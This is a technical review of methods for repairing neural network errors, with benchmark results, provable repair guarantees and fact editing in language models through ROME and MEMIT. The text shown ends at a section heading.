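On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the most common error was labelling cats as dogs. Sohn and colleagues used half of the test images to repair this error with Arachne, which corrected 83% of the cases in that half and 71% in the other half. Across five networks and three common errors in each, Arachne corrected 61.3% of the targeted errors on images not used for the repair, compared with 10.2% for Apricot. The comparison put Apricot at some disadvantage, because it aims to raise overall accuracy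 and Sohn and colleagues stopped it early to save time.

Repairing the cat error reduced accuracy on dogs. With α at 10, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points on cats and fell by 37 points on dogs. The network had become much more likely to classify a picture as a cat, whichever animal it showed. With α at 1, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on cats and fell by 3.8 points on dogs.

Arachne did much worse on mixed failures. Given a random tenth of all the errors on each of three datasets, it fixed between 8.7% and 13.0% of them. On CIFAR-10 it fixed about 200 errors across the whole test set but broke slightly more answers that had been right, for an average net loss of 14 correct answers. The paper's text gives a break rate of 0.3% for this test, but its table gives 3.1%, and only the higher figure fits the net loss. Changing a dozen weights may be enough to shift the boundary between two classes,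 but fixing a mixed batch of errors requires many different shifts.

Changing more weights can fix more of the targeted errors, but it can also break more right answers. In the *RepTran* paper, Ishimoto and colleagues tested Arachne and their extension of it, RepTran, on 18 sets of targeted errors in a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. Arachne changed 11 weights on average, fixed 17.1% of the errors and broke 0.2% of the right answers. RepTran changed 472 weights, fixed 74.7% of the errors and broke 1.5% of the right answers. In a typical case, RepTran would fix about 15 targeted errors and break about 130 right answers among 10,000 images.

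Most of RepTran's advantage disappeared when the researchers let a version of Arachne change 472 weights too. The two methods then did about equally well, although they had mostly chosen different weights across the settings tested. Changing 472 random weights fixed only 8.3% of the errors, so the choice of weights matters, but there seems to be no single set of weights responsible for the errors. Compared with RepTran, plain fine-tuning of the same part of the network fixed about 10% more errors, broke about 20% more right answers and took 84% less time on average.

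### Sixteen methods on five networks

Published results for different methods are hard to compare because each team chose its own datasets and some teams used test images to make the repair. Developers in an interview study gave this as a reason for not trusting the methods. You et al. therefore tested the 16 methods that were recent enough and that they could reproduce, all under the same conditions. They used separate images for making the repair, choosing its best version and running the final test, and ran each method three times.

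| Images | Network | Layers | Accuracy before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet5 | 8 | 97.90% |
| UTKFace (faces, two classes) | FaceNet | 11 | 90.33% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | VGG16 | 42 | 86.22% |
| CIFAR-10S (CIFAR-10 with some photos in grey) | ResNet18 | 69 | 65.54% |
| ImageNet (photos, 1,000 classes) | DenseNet121 | 249 | 71.70% |

Of the 80 combinations of method and network, 17 gave no usable result. Ten were incompatible, two crashed or found nothing to repair, and in the other five the repair cut the network's accuracy by more than 10%. Those five all used whole-model methods, and the results leave them out, so the averages below somewhat overstate how well whole-model methods perform.

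| Family | Errors fixed | Regressions, as a share of all test images | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Layers | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

Methods fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 remaining cases. Ten of those 11 cases used whole-model methods. The layer averages are based on only two methods and six cases.

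The repair rates from You and colleagues in the "errors fixed" column only make sense as shares of the errors, although their printed formula divides the number of fixes by the number of all test images. LeNet5 gets 97.90% of the 5,000 MNIST test images right, which leaves 105 errors. Apricot's repair rate there is over 70%, which would mean more than 3,500 fixes if it were a share of all the images.

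The other figures for this case confirm this reading. Accuracy rose by 1.18% of its old value, a net gain of about 58 right answers, while about 20 of the 5,000 images (0.39%) went from right to wrong. Apricot must therefore have fixed about 78 of the 105 errors, or 74%. This was among the best results in the study.

### Fixing more and breaking more

Whether a repair raises accuracy depends on how often the network was wrong before the repair, because an accurate network has few errors to fix and many right answers that the repair could break. If every repair performed at the average for its family of methods, whole-model repairs would raise accuracy only in networks that were wrong on more than about 13% of images. The threshold would be about 16% for layer methods and 23% for neuron methods.

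The methods that fixed the most answers also tended to break the most. Editable Training, which retrains a network with an added objective that makes its mistakes easier to correct, fixed 36% of the errors in one case, apparently CIFAR-10S, but turned about 12% of all answers from right to wrong. The network had made about 3,450 errors on 10,000 test images, so the method fixed roughly 1,250 answers and broke about as many, and accuracy hardly changed. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, neither fixed nor broke any answers on four of the datasets.

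Some trade-off is to be expected because a network uses the same weights for many inputs. A change that corrects a cat misclassified as a dog also affects other images near the boundary between the two classes, so some dogs may be misclassified as cats. Whole-model methods probably did better because they adjust all the weights together while training on many examples. You et al. suggest that changing a few neurons in isolation can disrupt how they work with the rest.

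Within each family, regressions also depended on how the method changed the weights. Among whole-model methods, regressions averaged 0.48% for DeepRepair, which fine-tunes on slightly altered data, and 2.25% for Apricot, which changes the weights more drastically. Among neuron methods, they averaged 0.48% for Arachne, which uses a limited search, and 4.05% for I-REPAIR, which adjusts its chosen weights by further training.

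Repairs can also affect robustness and fairness, which accuracy and regressions do not capture, and no method was among the best on every measure. HUDD raised accuracy by about 5% on CIFAR-10S, but in every test it made the network easier to fool with slightly altered images. On the face dataset, 3M-DNN increased a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44%, while INNER, a neuron method that compares internal features of right and wrong answers, reduced it by 34%.

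Running time varied even more than repair quality. On CIFAR-10, Apricot took 227 hours because it had to train 20 submodels. HUDD took just under seven hours, Arachne 19 minutes and 3M-DNN 49 seconds.

### Larger networks and unfinished training

Results got worse as the networks got deeper. Apricot's repair rate fell from over 70% on MNIST to 2.62% on CIFAR-10S, and on ImageNet it ruined the network. Arachne fixed about 24 of 7,075 errors on ImageNet (about 0.34%) and broke about as many right answers. Methods that fine-tune or retrain on selected data, including DeepRepair and HUDD, did better there.

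A study by You and colleagues concludes that current methods suit small models, but its design cannot separate the effect of a network's size from the effect of its task's difficulty. Each network had its own dataset, and the deepest one also had to choose among 1,000 classes. A deeper network is also not always a larger one, since DenseNet121 has about 8 million weights, fewer than the shallower VGG16.

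An earlier comparison, *AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022), applied Apricot and DeepRepair to the same three network designs, with 18, 34 and 50 layers, on two datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the networks started with accuracies of 91% to 94%, accuracy fell in five of the six cases. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they started at 44% to 47% and gained between 9 and 21 percentage points. With both methods, the 50-layer network gained at least as much on CIFAR-100 as the 18-layer one, so greater depth did not hinder repair on that dataset.

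A likely explanation is that the CIFAR-100 networks had not finished learning, and "repair" partly completed their training. Sohn and colleagues suspected the same of Apricot's original results. The networks in its first evaluation had trained for a preset time. When they trained the same designs until the networks stopped improving, Apricot changed nothing in two out of three. Before crediting a repair method with a gain, a developer should therefore check whether ordinary training would produce the same gain.

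### Forecasting whether a repair will work

Ishimoto and colleagues forecast which answers Arachne would fix or break using four numbers calculated from the unrepaired network's output for each labelled image: the entropy of its output probabilities, the gap between its two highest probabilities, the probability of the correct label, and the loss. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, did at least as well as two more complex models at forecasting which correct answers Arachne would break.

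They trained the forecasts on the outcomes of nine Arachne repairs and tested them on other images from the same nine repairs. A developer with a new network would need forecasts that work for a repair nobody has run yet, which is harder. They also balanced the data so that Arachne had broken half of the originally right answers in it. In practice Arachne breaks a few per cent or less, so the forecast probabilities would be far too high until someone recalibrated them, even if they ranked the images correctly.

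The same group later extended the approach to four repair methods and ten datasets, and used the forecasts to choose a method. On average, this saved about 16% of the time compared with a naive approach, which is useful when repairs are slow. The chosen method met the developer's stated needs in only 16 of 24 cases, so a developer still has to test the repaired network.

### Choosing between the old network and the repaired one

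After the repair, a developer who keeps the old network can also use confidence to decide which of the two networks to rely on for each image. A study by You and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. Soft voting averages the probabilities from both networks and picks the label with the highest average. Hard voting picks the label that most networks choose. With only two networks, every disagreement is a tie, so the more confident network's label is used.

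This works only if the two confidence scores are comparable. Suppose the old network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.70, and the repaired network gives the wrong one 0.80. The repaired network's answer is used, and the user sees a regression. If the repaired network is generally overconfident, temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers its 0.80 to 0.67, and the old network's correct answer is used instead. Temperature scaling can therefore change which network's answer is used without changing either network's own answer. The methods of You and colleagues include temperature scaling and two others that estimate each network's uncertainty, one by adding noise to the image and the other by randomly switching off some of the network's neurons.

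They tried these methods on five repaired networks and give detailed results for one, the face classifier repaired by Apricot. Every method reduced regressions, unequal treatment and vulnerability to altered images, while accuracy stayed fairly high. They report similar trends in the other four. The improvement is limited because the right answers that a repair breaks tend to be ones the old network was unsure about, and a confident mistake by the repaired network will still override them.

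Disagreement between the original and repaired networks can also be used to predict failures, because they disagree on every regression. For Apricot on MNIST, they would disagree on the 78 fixes, the 20 regressions and at most 27 other images. A person who checked those 98 to 125 images, about 2% of the total, could catch every regression. The remaining errors would be images to which both networks gave the same wrong label. This method requires running both networks on every image and having someone available to check the disagreements.

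### How far the results extend

The networks that You and colleagues tested were all image classifiers, and none was a transformer. RepTran's tests used a transformer, but again only for images. Sohn and colleagues ran one test of Arachne on text, but it was still a classification task, in which a small network of an older type sorted tweets about airlines into positive, neutral and negative. Arachne reduced the network's most common error, labelling negative tweets as neutral.

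Some newer neuron methods target other defects. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports good results in removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, and in reducing unfairness and vulnerability to altered images. The method finds the neurons behind a backdoor by comparing the faulty network with a clean one, but for an ordinary error there is usually no clean network to compare with.

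Repairing language models is a different problem because they have billions of weights and can give the same wrong answer in many wordings. Ishimoto and colleagues leave open whether their method would work at that scale or finish in a practical amount of time.

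## Can a repair come with a guarantee?

With a search method such as Arachne, a developer finds out how many failures it fixed only by testing afterwards. Another group of methods starts from a list of answers that the repaired network must give, and solves for weights that give them:

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to f(x_i; θ′) = y_i for every listed input x_i

Here ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the size of the change, measured for example as the largest change to any single weight. Keeping it small is meant to preserve the network's other behaviour. If every constraint limits a weighted sum of the unknowns, and the size is measured in a simple way like this, the problem is a linear program. Standard software solves linear programs quickly, and either returns the best solution or proves that no solution exists.

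### Repairing the last layer

A classifier's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of activations, so requiring the correct class to have the highest logit puts linear constraints on that layer's weights. Suppose the activations for some image are (1, 2), class A has weights (1, 0) and class B has weights (0, 1). A's logit is 1 and B's is 2, so the classifier outputs B, but the correct class is A.

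Suppose the repair must make A win by 0.1, and let δ be the largest change to any weight. The most efficient change raises both of A's weights by δ and lowers both of B's by δ. A's logit becomes 1 + 3δ and B's becomes 2 − 3δ, so A leads by 6δ − 1. That lead reaches 0.1 when δ is 1.1/6, or about 0.183. A then wins by 1.55 to 1.45, and no smaller δ is enough.

Suppose a second image has activations (1, 1.2), and the classifier correctly labelled it B before the repair. After the repair, A scores about 1.40 and B about 0.80, so the repair has caused a regression even though it is certain to work on its target.

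The developer can add the second image to the list and require B to win there by 0.1. A solution still exists, but δ grows from 0.183 to 0.7. The new weights are (0.3, 0.625) for A and (0.7, 0.375) for B. The network used to classify an image with activations (1, 0) as A, by 1 to 0, but now classifies it as B, by 0.7 to 0.3. If the developer also requires A to win there, no solution exists. A's lead over B changes at a constant rate as the second activation rises from 0 to 1.2 to 2 across the three images, so it can't go from positive to negative and back to positive. To repair all three images, the developer would have to change an earlier layer.

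### Why hidden layers are harder

Many networks pass each neuron's weighted sum z through the ReLU function, max(0, z), which switches the neuron off when z is negative. If a neuron computes max(0, w − 1) for some input, raising the weight w from 0 to 1 does nothing, but raising it from 1 to 2 lifts the output from 0 to 1. The weight therefore affects both whether the neuron is on and how large its output is. An exact solver may have to consider every combination of neurons being on or off, and 20 neurons have more than a million combinations.

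*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) points out that repairing even one hidden layer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. An earlier exact method by Goldberger and colleagues had repaired only three inputs after several days on a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's own method, PRDNN, runs two copies of the network side by side. The first copy keeps the original weights and decides which neurons are on. The second computes the output using those decisions, and the repair changes one layer of this copy only. If the neuron above starts with w = 2, it is on. In the second copy its output is then w − 1 for any new w, even when that is negative. The network's output for an input x becomes

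N′(x) = N(x) + JΔ

where Δ is the list of weight changes and J holds the sensitivity of the output to each weight in that layer. The formula is exact, not an approximation, so a linear program can find the smallest repair of the layer or prove that it has none.

### From single inputs to whole regions

The guarantee described so far covers a list of individual inputs. A rule for an aircraft controller has to hold over a range of positions, which contains infinitely many inputs. PRDNN can cover them all because a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions. Within each region, the same neurons are on and the output is a linear function of the input. A linear function takes its extreme values at the region's corners, so if the output is acceptable at every corner, it is acceptable everywhere inside. The repair doesn't move the borders between regions, because PRDNN never changes the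 first copy.

Repairing a network at the two ends of a range does not guarantee correct outputs throughout the range if a border lies between them. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network whose output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for all inputs from 1.5 to 3. Repairing the network only at the two ends gives acceptable outputs of 0.35 and 0.40 there, but the output at 2 is 0.53.

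Sotoudeh and Thakur tested PRDNN on three networks and compared it with fine-tuning. The last two columns give the percentage points of accuracy lost on inputs that the network should have continued to get right.

| Network | Parameters | Guaranteed inputs | Lost by PRDNN | Lost by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (photos, nine classes) | 727,626 | 752 photos | 5.3 | 13.4 or 15.4 |
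| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines from a clear digit to a foggy one | 2.4 | 3.2 or 31.4 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | 10 flat slices of the input space | 0 | 11.9 |

The 752 photos came from a collection that image classifiers often get wrong, and SqueezeNet's accuracy on them rose from 18.6% to 100%. Of the ten layers that Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair, seven had a solution, two provably had none, and the attempt on the last ran out of time. The table gives the layer with the smallest loss. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test whether the repair helped with new photos of this kind.

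For the digits, the guarantee covers every strength of fog along the 100 lines. On a separate test set of foggy digits, PRDNN raised accuracy from 19.5% to 62.4%. Fine-tuning, which has no guarantee, reached 79.5% with one choice of settings and 57.2% with another, and the second choice also caused the 31-point loss on clear digits. PRDNN did not generalise better than well-tuned fine-tuning, but it had the advantage of having no such settings to get wrong.

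The aircraft network takes five numbers as input, but the software for finding linear regions could handle only two dimensions for a network of that size. The guarantee therefore covers only ten flat slices of the five-dimensional input space, which make up none of its volume. Outside those slices, PRDNN corrected 5,176 of 5,466 sampled violations of the safety rule. It introduced no errors on another 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly, whereas fine-tuning introduced 650.

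### A patch for one region

PRDNN's new weights can change the output in any region, however far from the failure. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) describes REASSURE, which confines the change to the region containing the failing input.

1. Describe that region, A, by a list of inequalities, one for each neuron that would switch at its border.
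2. Solve a linear program for the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes the output acceptable throughout A.
3. Build a small support network g(x) that equals 1 inside A and falls to 0 a short distance outside it.
4. Add h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K) to the original output, where K is at least as large as p ever gets in either direction.

Inside A, g is 1, so h = ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p) = p and the full correction applies. Where g is 0, both terms are zero and the output is unchanged. For example, suppose a network takes a number x from 0 to 2, and its output must never exceed 2. Between 1 and 2 it computes 2x − 1, which rises to 3. Adding the correction p(x) = 1 − x gives x, which stays within the limit, and the correction is zero at the border x = 1.

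Fu and Li prove that a patch exists for any failing input. If g falls steeply enough, the output does not change in any region that doesn't touch A. The output can change in regions that do touch A, but any of them that met the written requirement before the patch will still meet it.

REASSURE fixed all 100 listed failures of a digit classifier with about 269,000 parameters. Those failures came from the 10,000 test images, so the fixes alone account for the rise in test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. A lookup table of the 100 images would have produced the same gain. This may also help explain why layer methods, including REASSURE, did poorly on new images in the comparison by You and colleagues.

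Locality is more useful when the failing region itself matters. In a simplified collision-avoidance network with about 3,000 parameters, REASSURE repaired all 87 regions that broke a rule about which way to turn. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, compared with 85.6% after PRDNN's repair. Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches would add about 5,700, almost twice as many as the original network had.

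Fu and Li's largest test used a modified version of the image classifier AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters and ten classes. A region in pixel space has too many borders to handle easily, so they attached the patch near the end of the network. The patch fixed all 50 listed photos and reduced accuracy on ordinary photos from 83.1% to 81.3%, while repair with PRDNN reduced it to 68.9%. Because the patch is near the end, the locality guarantee applies to late activations rather than pixels, so the repair can change the network's output for a photo that looks quite different from the listed ones if its activations are similar.

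### Changing only the existing weights

PRDNN doubles the number of parameters, and its output can jump at the border between two regions. Tao and colleagues avoid both problems with APRNN, which changes a network's parameters but not its structure. For each listed input, APRNN records which neurons are on and requires every neuron to stay on or off as before. The output is then linear in one layer's weights and in the biases (constants added to each neuron's sum) of that layer and the later ones. To repair a whole region, APRNN first adjusts the weights until no border runs through it, and then repairs the region's corners.

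APRNN's constraints are stricter than necessary. They rule out repairs that work by switching a neuron on for a listed input, so APRNN may fail even when a repair exists. Tao and colleagues ran it on the image classifiers VGG19 and ResNet152, which have about 144 million and 60 million parameters. They report that it was faster than PRDNN and REASSURE and generalised better. Its running time grows moderately with the number of corners, but a box has 32 corners in five dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ around a 784-pixel image of a digit.

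*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses a method that needs less computation and works through a hidden layer. For each class, it looks for a pattern of on and off neurons that correctly labelled images share, then solves for weights that give the failing images the same pattern. In a toy example, changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches off a neuron and corrects the answer. Images with the pattern tend to be labelled correctly, but not always, so the solver guarantees the pattern but not the correct label. NNrepair raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on images carrying an attacker's hidden trigger and by up to 10.40 points on images altered to fool the network. For ordinary errors, it raised overall accuracy by 0.20 points.

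### What a guarantee is worth

Anyone can check a guarantee about listed inputs by running the repaired network on them. In the SqueezeNet test, fine-tuning also got all 752 photos right. If no repair of a layer exists, a linear program also proves that, so a developer doesn't spend days adjusting settings to find one. A guarantee over a region is more valuable because testing can't cover infinitely many inputs.

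Even the smallest change to a network's weights can greatly change its behaviour. Goldberger and colleagues used a solver to make minimal changes to the output layer of a digit classifier to remove a watermark, a set of images that the network had learned to label in a secret way so that its owner could identify it. Fu and Li examined the repaired classifier. When the method had 25 watermark images to relabel, it succeeded on all of them, but accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 96.8% to 6.7%.

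Computation is another limit, because the linear program has an unknown for every weight in the layer and constraints for every listed input or corner. For the 100 foggy lines, PRDNN took 18 seconds to repair the digit classifier's small last layer and 11 minutes to repair the layer before it. Sotoudeh and Thakur left out the first layer because it had too many weights.

Many of the methods also depend on a particular kind of network, which is partly why You and colleagues tested only two of the 11 layer methods they listed. Region guarantees need activation functions made of straight pieces, like ReLU. Transformers mostly use smooth activation functions, and their attention blocks multiply activations by each other, so they don't have the linear regions these guarantees need.

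### Attempts on transformers

One way around this is to leave most of the transformer unchanged. PRoViT, the method in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024), guarantees correct labels for a chosen set of images. Ishimoto and colleagues explain that it remains practical on large networks because it changes only the final layer. That layer has few weights when there are few classes, so a long list of constraints can make the repair impossible, as in the example with three images.

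*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes weights one layer further back. It repairs BERT and DistilBERT, language models with about 110 million and 66 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify text. The developer lists the failures to fix and the inputs whose answers must not change. WARP approximates the effect of a weight change as linear, solves for a small change that satisfies these constraints, applies it and repeats. It stops when the actual network gets every listed failure right by a set margin, which took four to six rounds.

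In one test, DistilBERT had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. WARP fixed all 108 listed failures, which were sentences that attackers had altered to fool such models, and the network still classified all 800 protected reviews correctly. Hsu and colleagues also checked 2,000 other reviews that the network had classified correctly just before this step, and it now got 8.6% of them wrong. The guarantee did not extend to these reviews, although they came from the same source as the protected ones. When the researchers protected no inputs, accuracy on other text fell to nearly zero.

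WARP generalised to new attacks on this task, raising accuracy from 22.3% to 69.0%. Fine-tuning the whole network also fixed all 108 failures and introduced somewhat fewer errors on the other reviews, but it reached only 50.2% on new attacks. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, WARP's accuracy on new attacks was 44% for DistilBERT and 48% for BERT, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two labels.

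All of these networks choose from a fixed list of labels, so "right by a margin" has a clear meaning. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may need a new definition before their method can apply to generated text. Most methods for editing facts in language models have no such guarantee, although some allow only weight changes that barely change the network's response to a sample of other text.

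## How is a single wrong fact changed inside a language model?

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and the relation but replaces the object, for example with Paris. The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on a sentence containing the new fact, but one sentence does not specify which other prompts the change should affect. Many weight changes make "Paris" more likely after "The Space Needle is in", and some of them also make it more likely after the name of any building.

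In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measured this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, and edited 2,000 of them into GPT-J one at a time. They chose false statements because a model may already favour a true one, which makes the edit look easier than it is. In the table, an edit succeeds on a prompt if the new object becomes more likely than the true one. Nearby subjects are those that share the true object, such as other buildings in Seattle, and for them the true object should remain more likely.

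| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Nearby subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Edits made by plain fine-tuning still worked when the prompt was reworded, but the model also gave the new object to almost every nearby subject. Limiting the change to each weight protected the nearby subjects, but the edit then failed on about half of the rewordings. Meng and colleagues used this limited fine-tuning to teach the smaller model GPT-2 XL that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then wrote that he had helped to develop vaccines in response to one prompt, but that he had discovered radium in response to another.

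Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, instead penalised changes to the model's output on other text. On a different editing task with GPT-J, this cut the success rate of fine-tuning from 80% to 36%.

### The MLP as a store of facts

Most of the more targeted methods treat an MLP block as a lookup memory. The first half of the block produces a list of activations k, called the key, and the second half multiplies it by a weight matrix W to give the value v = Wk. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key would identify the subject, and the value would contain stored information about it, including its city.

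A single matrix can store many such pairs. If the keys have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, W can return every value exactly. Real keys overlap, so the best W is a compromise that minimizes the total squared error Σ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖². Language models aren't trained to solve this problem, so treating W as its solution is an assumption.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, trace the idea to a 2020 paper by Bau and others, who treated a layer of an image-generating network as a memory and wrote new content into it. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), including Bau, then edited image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. A classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because most photos of cows show them in pastures. Santurkar and colleagues changed this kind of rule inside the network, which took almost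 no new data, whereas a data-based repair would require collecting photos of cows elsewhere.

### Deriving the ROME update

ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, applies the same idea to a language model. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the old keys, and V the matrix of their values. Let k′ be the key of the subject to edit, v′ the value it should return, and W′ the new weight matrix. ROME solves

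minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k′ = v′

The new pair has to hold exactly, and the old pairs should hold as well as possible.

1. The old matrix W already fits the old pairs as well as possible, so the derivative of the squared error is zero there. This gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix.
2. The constraint adds one term, with an unknown column of numbers Λ: W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk′ᵀ.
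3. Write C for KKᵀ, which records how strongly the old keys use each direction. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λk′ᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ.
4. Multiplying both sides by k′ and using W′k′ = v′ gives Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′).

The change to W is "rank one", meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. This leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

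For any other key k, the edit changes the output by

(v′ − Wk′) · (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′)

The first factor is the change ROME makes for the edited subject. The fraction measures how much k overlaps with the edited key, with C adjusting for how common each direction is. Every other subject therefore gets a multiple of the same change.

In a two-dimensional example, W and C are both the identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself. The edit must map the key k′ = (1, 0) to the value v′ = (1, 1). The gap v′ − Wk′ is (0, 1), the denominator is 1, and the new matrix W′ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

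| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a related subject | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.4) |

The related key overlaps with the edited one by 0.8, so it gets 80% of a change meant for another subject.

C can shift this damage away from common keys. C is the identity matrix when the old keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), once each. If the old keys also include nine copies of (0.8, 0.6), the same edit now gives (0.8, 0.79) for that key, much closer to its old value. But the key (0, 1), which the edit did not change before, now gives (0, −0.02), so its stored value has almost disappeared. Three keys cannot all be independent in two dimensions. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but it also stores far more keys.

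### Finding the key and the value

To get k′, ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, one at a time, and averages the activations at the name's last token. It estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

ROME finds v′ with a small optimisation, searching for a list of numbers that would make the new object as likely as possible if the MLP produced that list at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris but still describes it as a tower. The weights stay fixed during the search, and the formula then writes v′ into W.

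Only ROME did well on all three measures in the first table. On zsRE, an easier set of 10,000 question-answering facts, it succeeded on 99.8% of the edited statements, about the same as plain fine-tuning. The CounterFact scores somewhat overstate success, because an edit counts if the new object is more likely than the old one, even though the model might write something else.

Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited by ROME and by limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to pick ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent. A successful edit can also lead to other false claims. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that Pierre Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit.

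### How causal tracing chose the layer

ROME changes one matrix in one layer. Meng and colleagues chose the layer using causal tracing, which runs the model on the same prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, record every activation as the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown".
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens. "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
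3. In the restored run, add the same noise, but put back the clean activations at one token in one layer. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second run and the third measures how much those activations matter. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of which activations matter most.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 percentage points. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP or attention blocks at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention blocks only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts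 about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the object.

They then made ROME edits at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, which fits the tracing results. But restoring a single MLP block generally had a negligible effect, so tracing identified a range of layers rather than a single layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which disputes that tracing is a good guide to where to edit, reports that ROME uses layer 6 by default for GPT-J because of averaged tracing results.

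### Thousands of edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its errors accumulate. On GPT-J, it worked well for 10 successive edits but was getting worse by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which makes many edits together.

MEMIT drops the requirement that each new pair hold exactly. It adds the squared errors on the new pairs to those on the old ones and minimises the total. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between the two methods, and it is what gives MEMIT a simple formula for a whole batch:

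Δ = RK′ᵀ(C₀ + K′K′ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to W, and the columns of K′ are the new keys. Each column of R is the difference between the value a new key should return and the value it returns now. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of old keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old facts get.

In the two-dimensional case, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT returns (1, 0.5) for the edited key (1, 0) instead of the intended (1, 1). For the related key (0.8, 0.6), it returns (0.8, 1.0), while ROME returns (0.8, 1.4). MEMIT causes half as much unwanted change to the related key here because it makes only half the intended edit. With few edits on GPT-J, ROME generalised better to rewordings but disturbed facts about nearby subjects slightly more.

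MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. It then changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current state and that target, layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after changing each layer, because each change affects all later layers.

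The main test put 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J:

| Method | Edited statements | Rewordings | Nearby subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME scored the same as random guessing between the two objects, and its text no longer matched the facts it was meant to state. Fine-tuning scored reasonably well, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write usable text. MEMIT took 7.4 hours, a little under three seconds per fact. It also worked on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, with slightly lower scores.

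Some facts were harder to change than others, and every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. MEMIT and ROME also store a fact in only one direction, so editing "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" does not change how the model completes "The CEO of Apple is", which needs a separate edit.

### Training a network to make the edits

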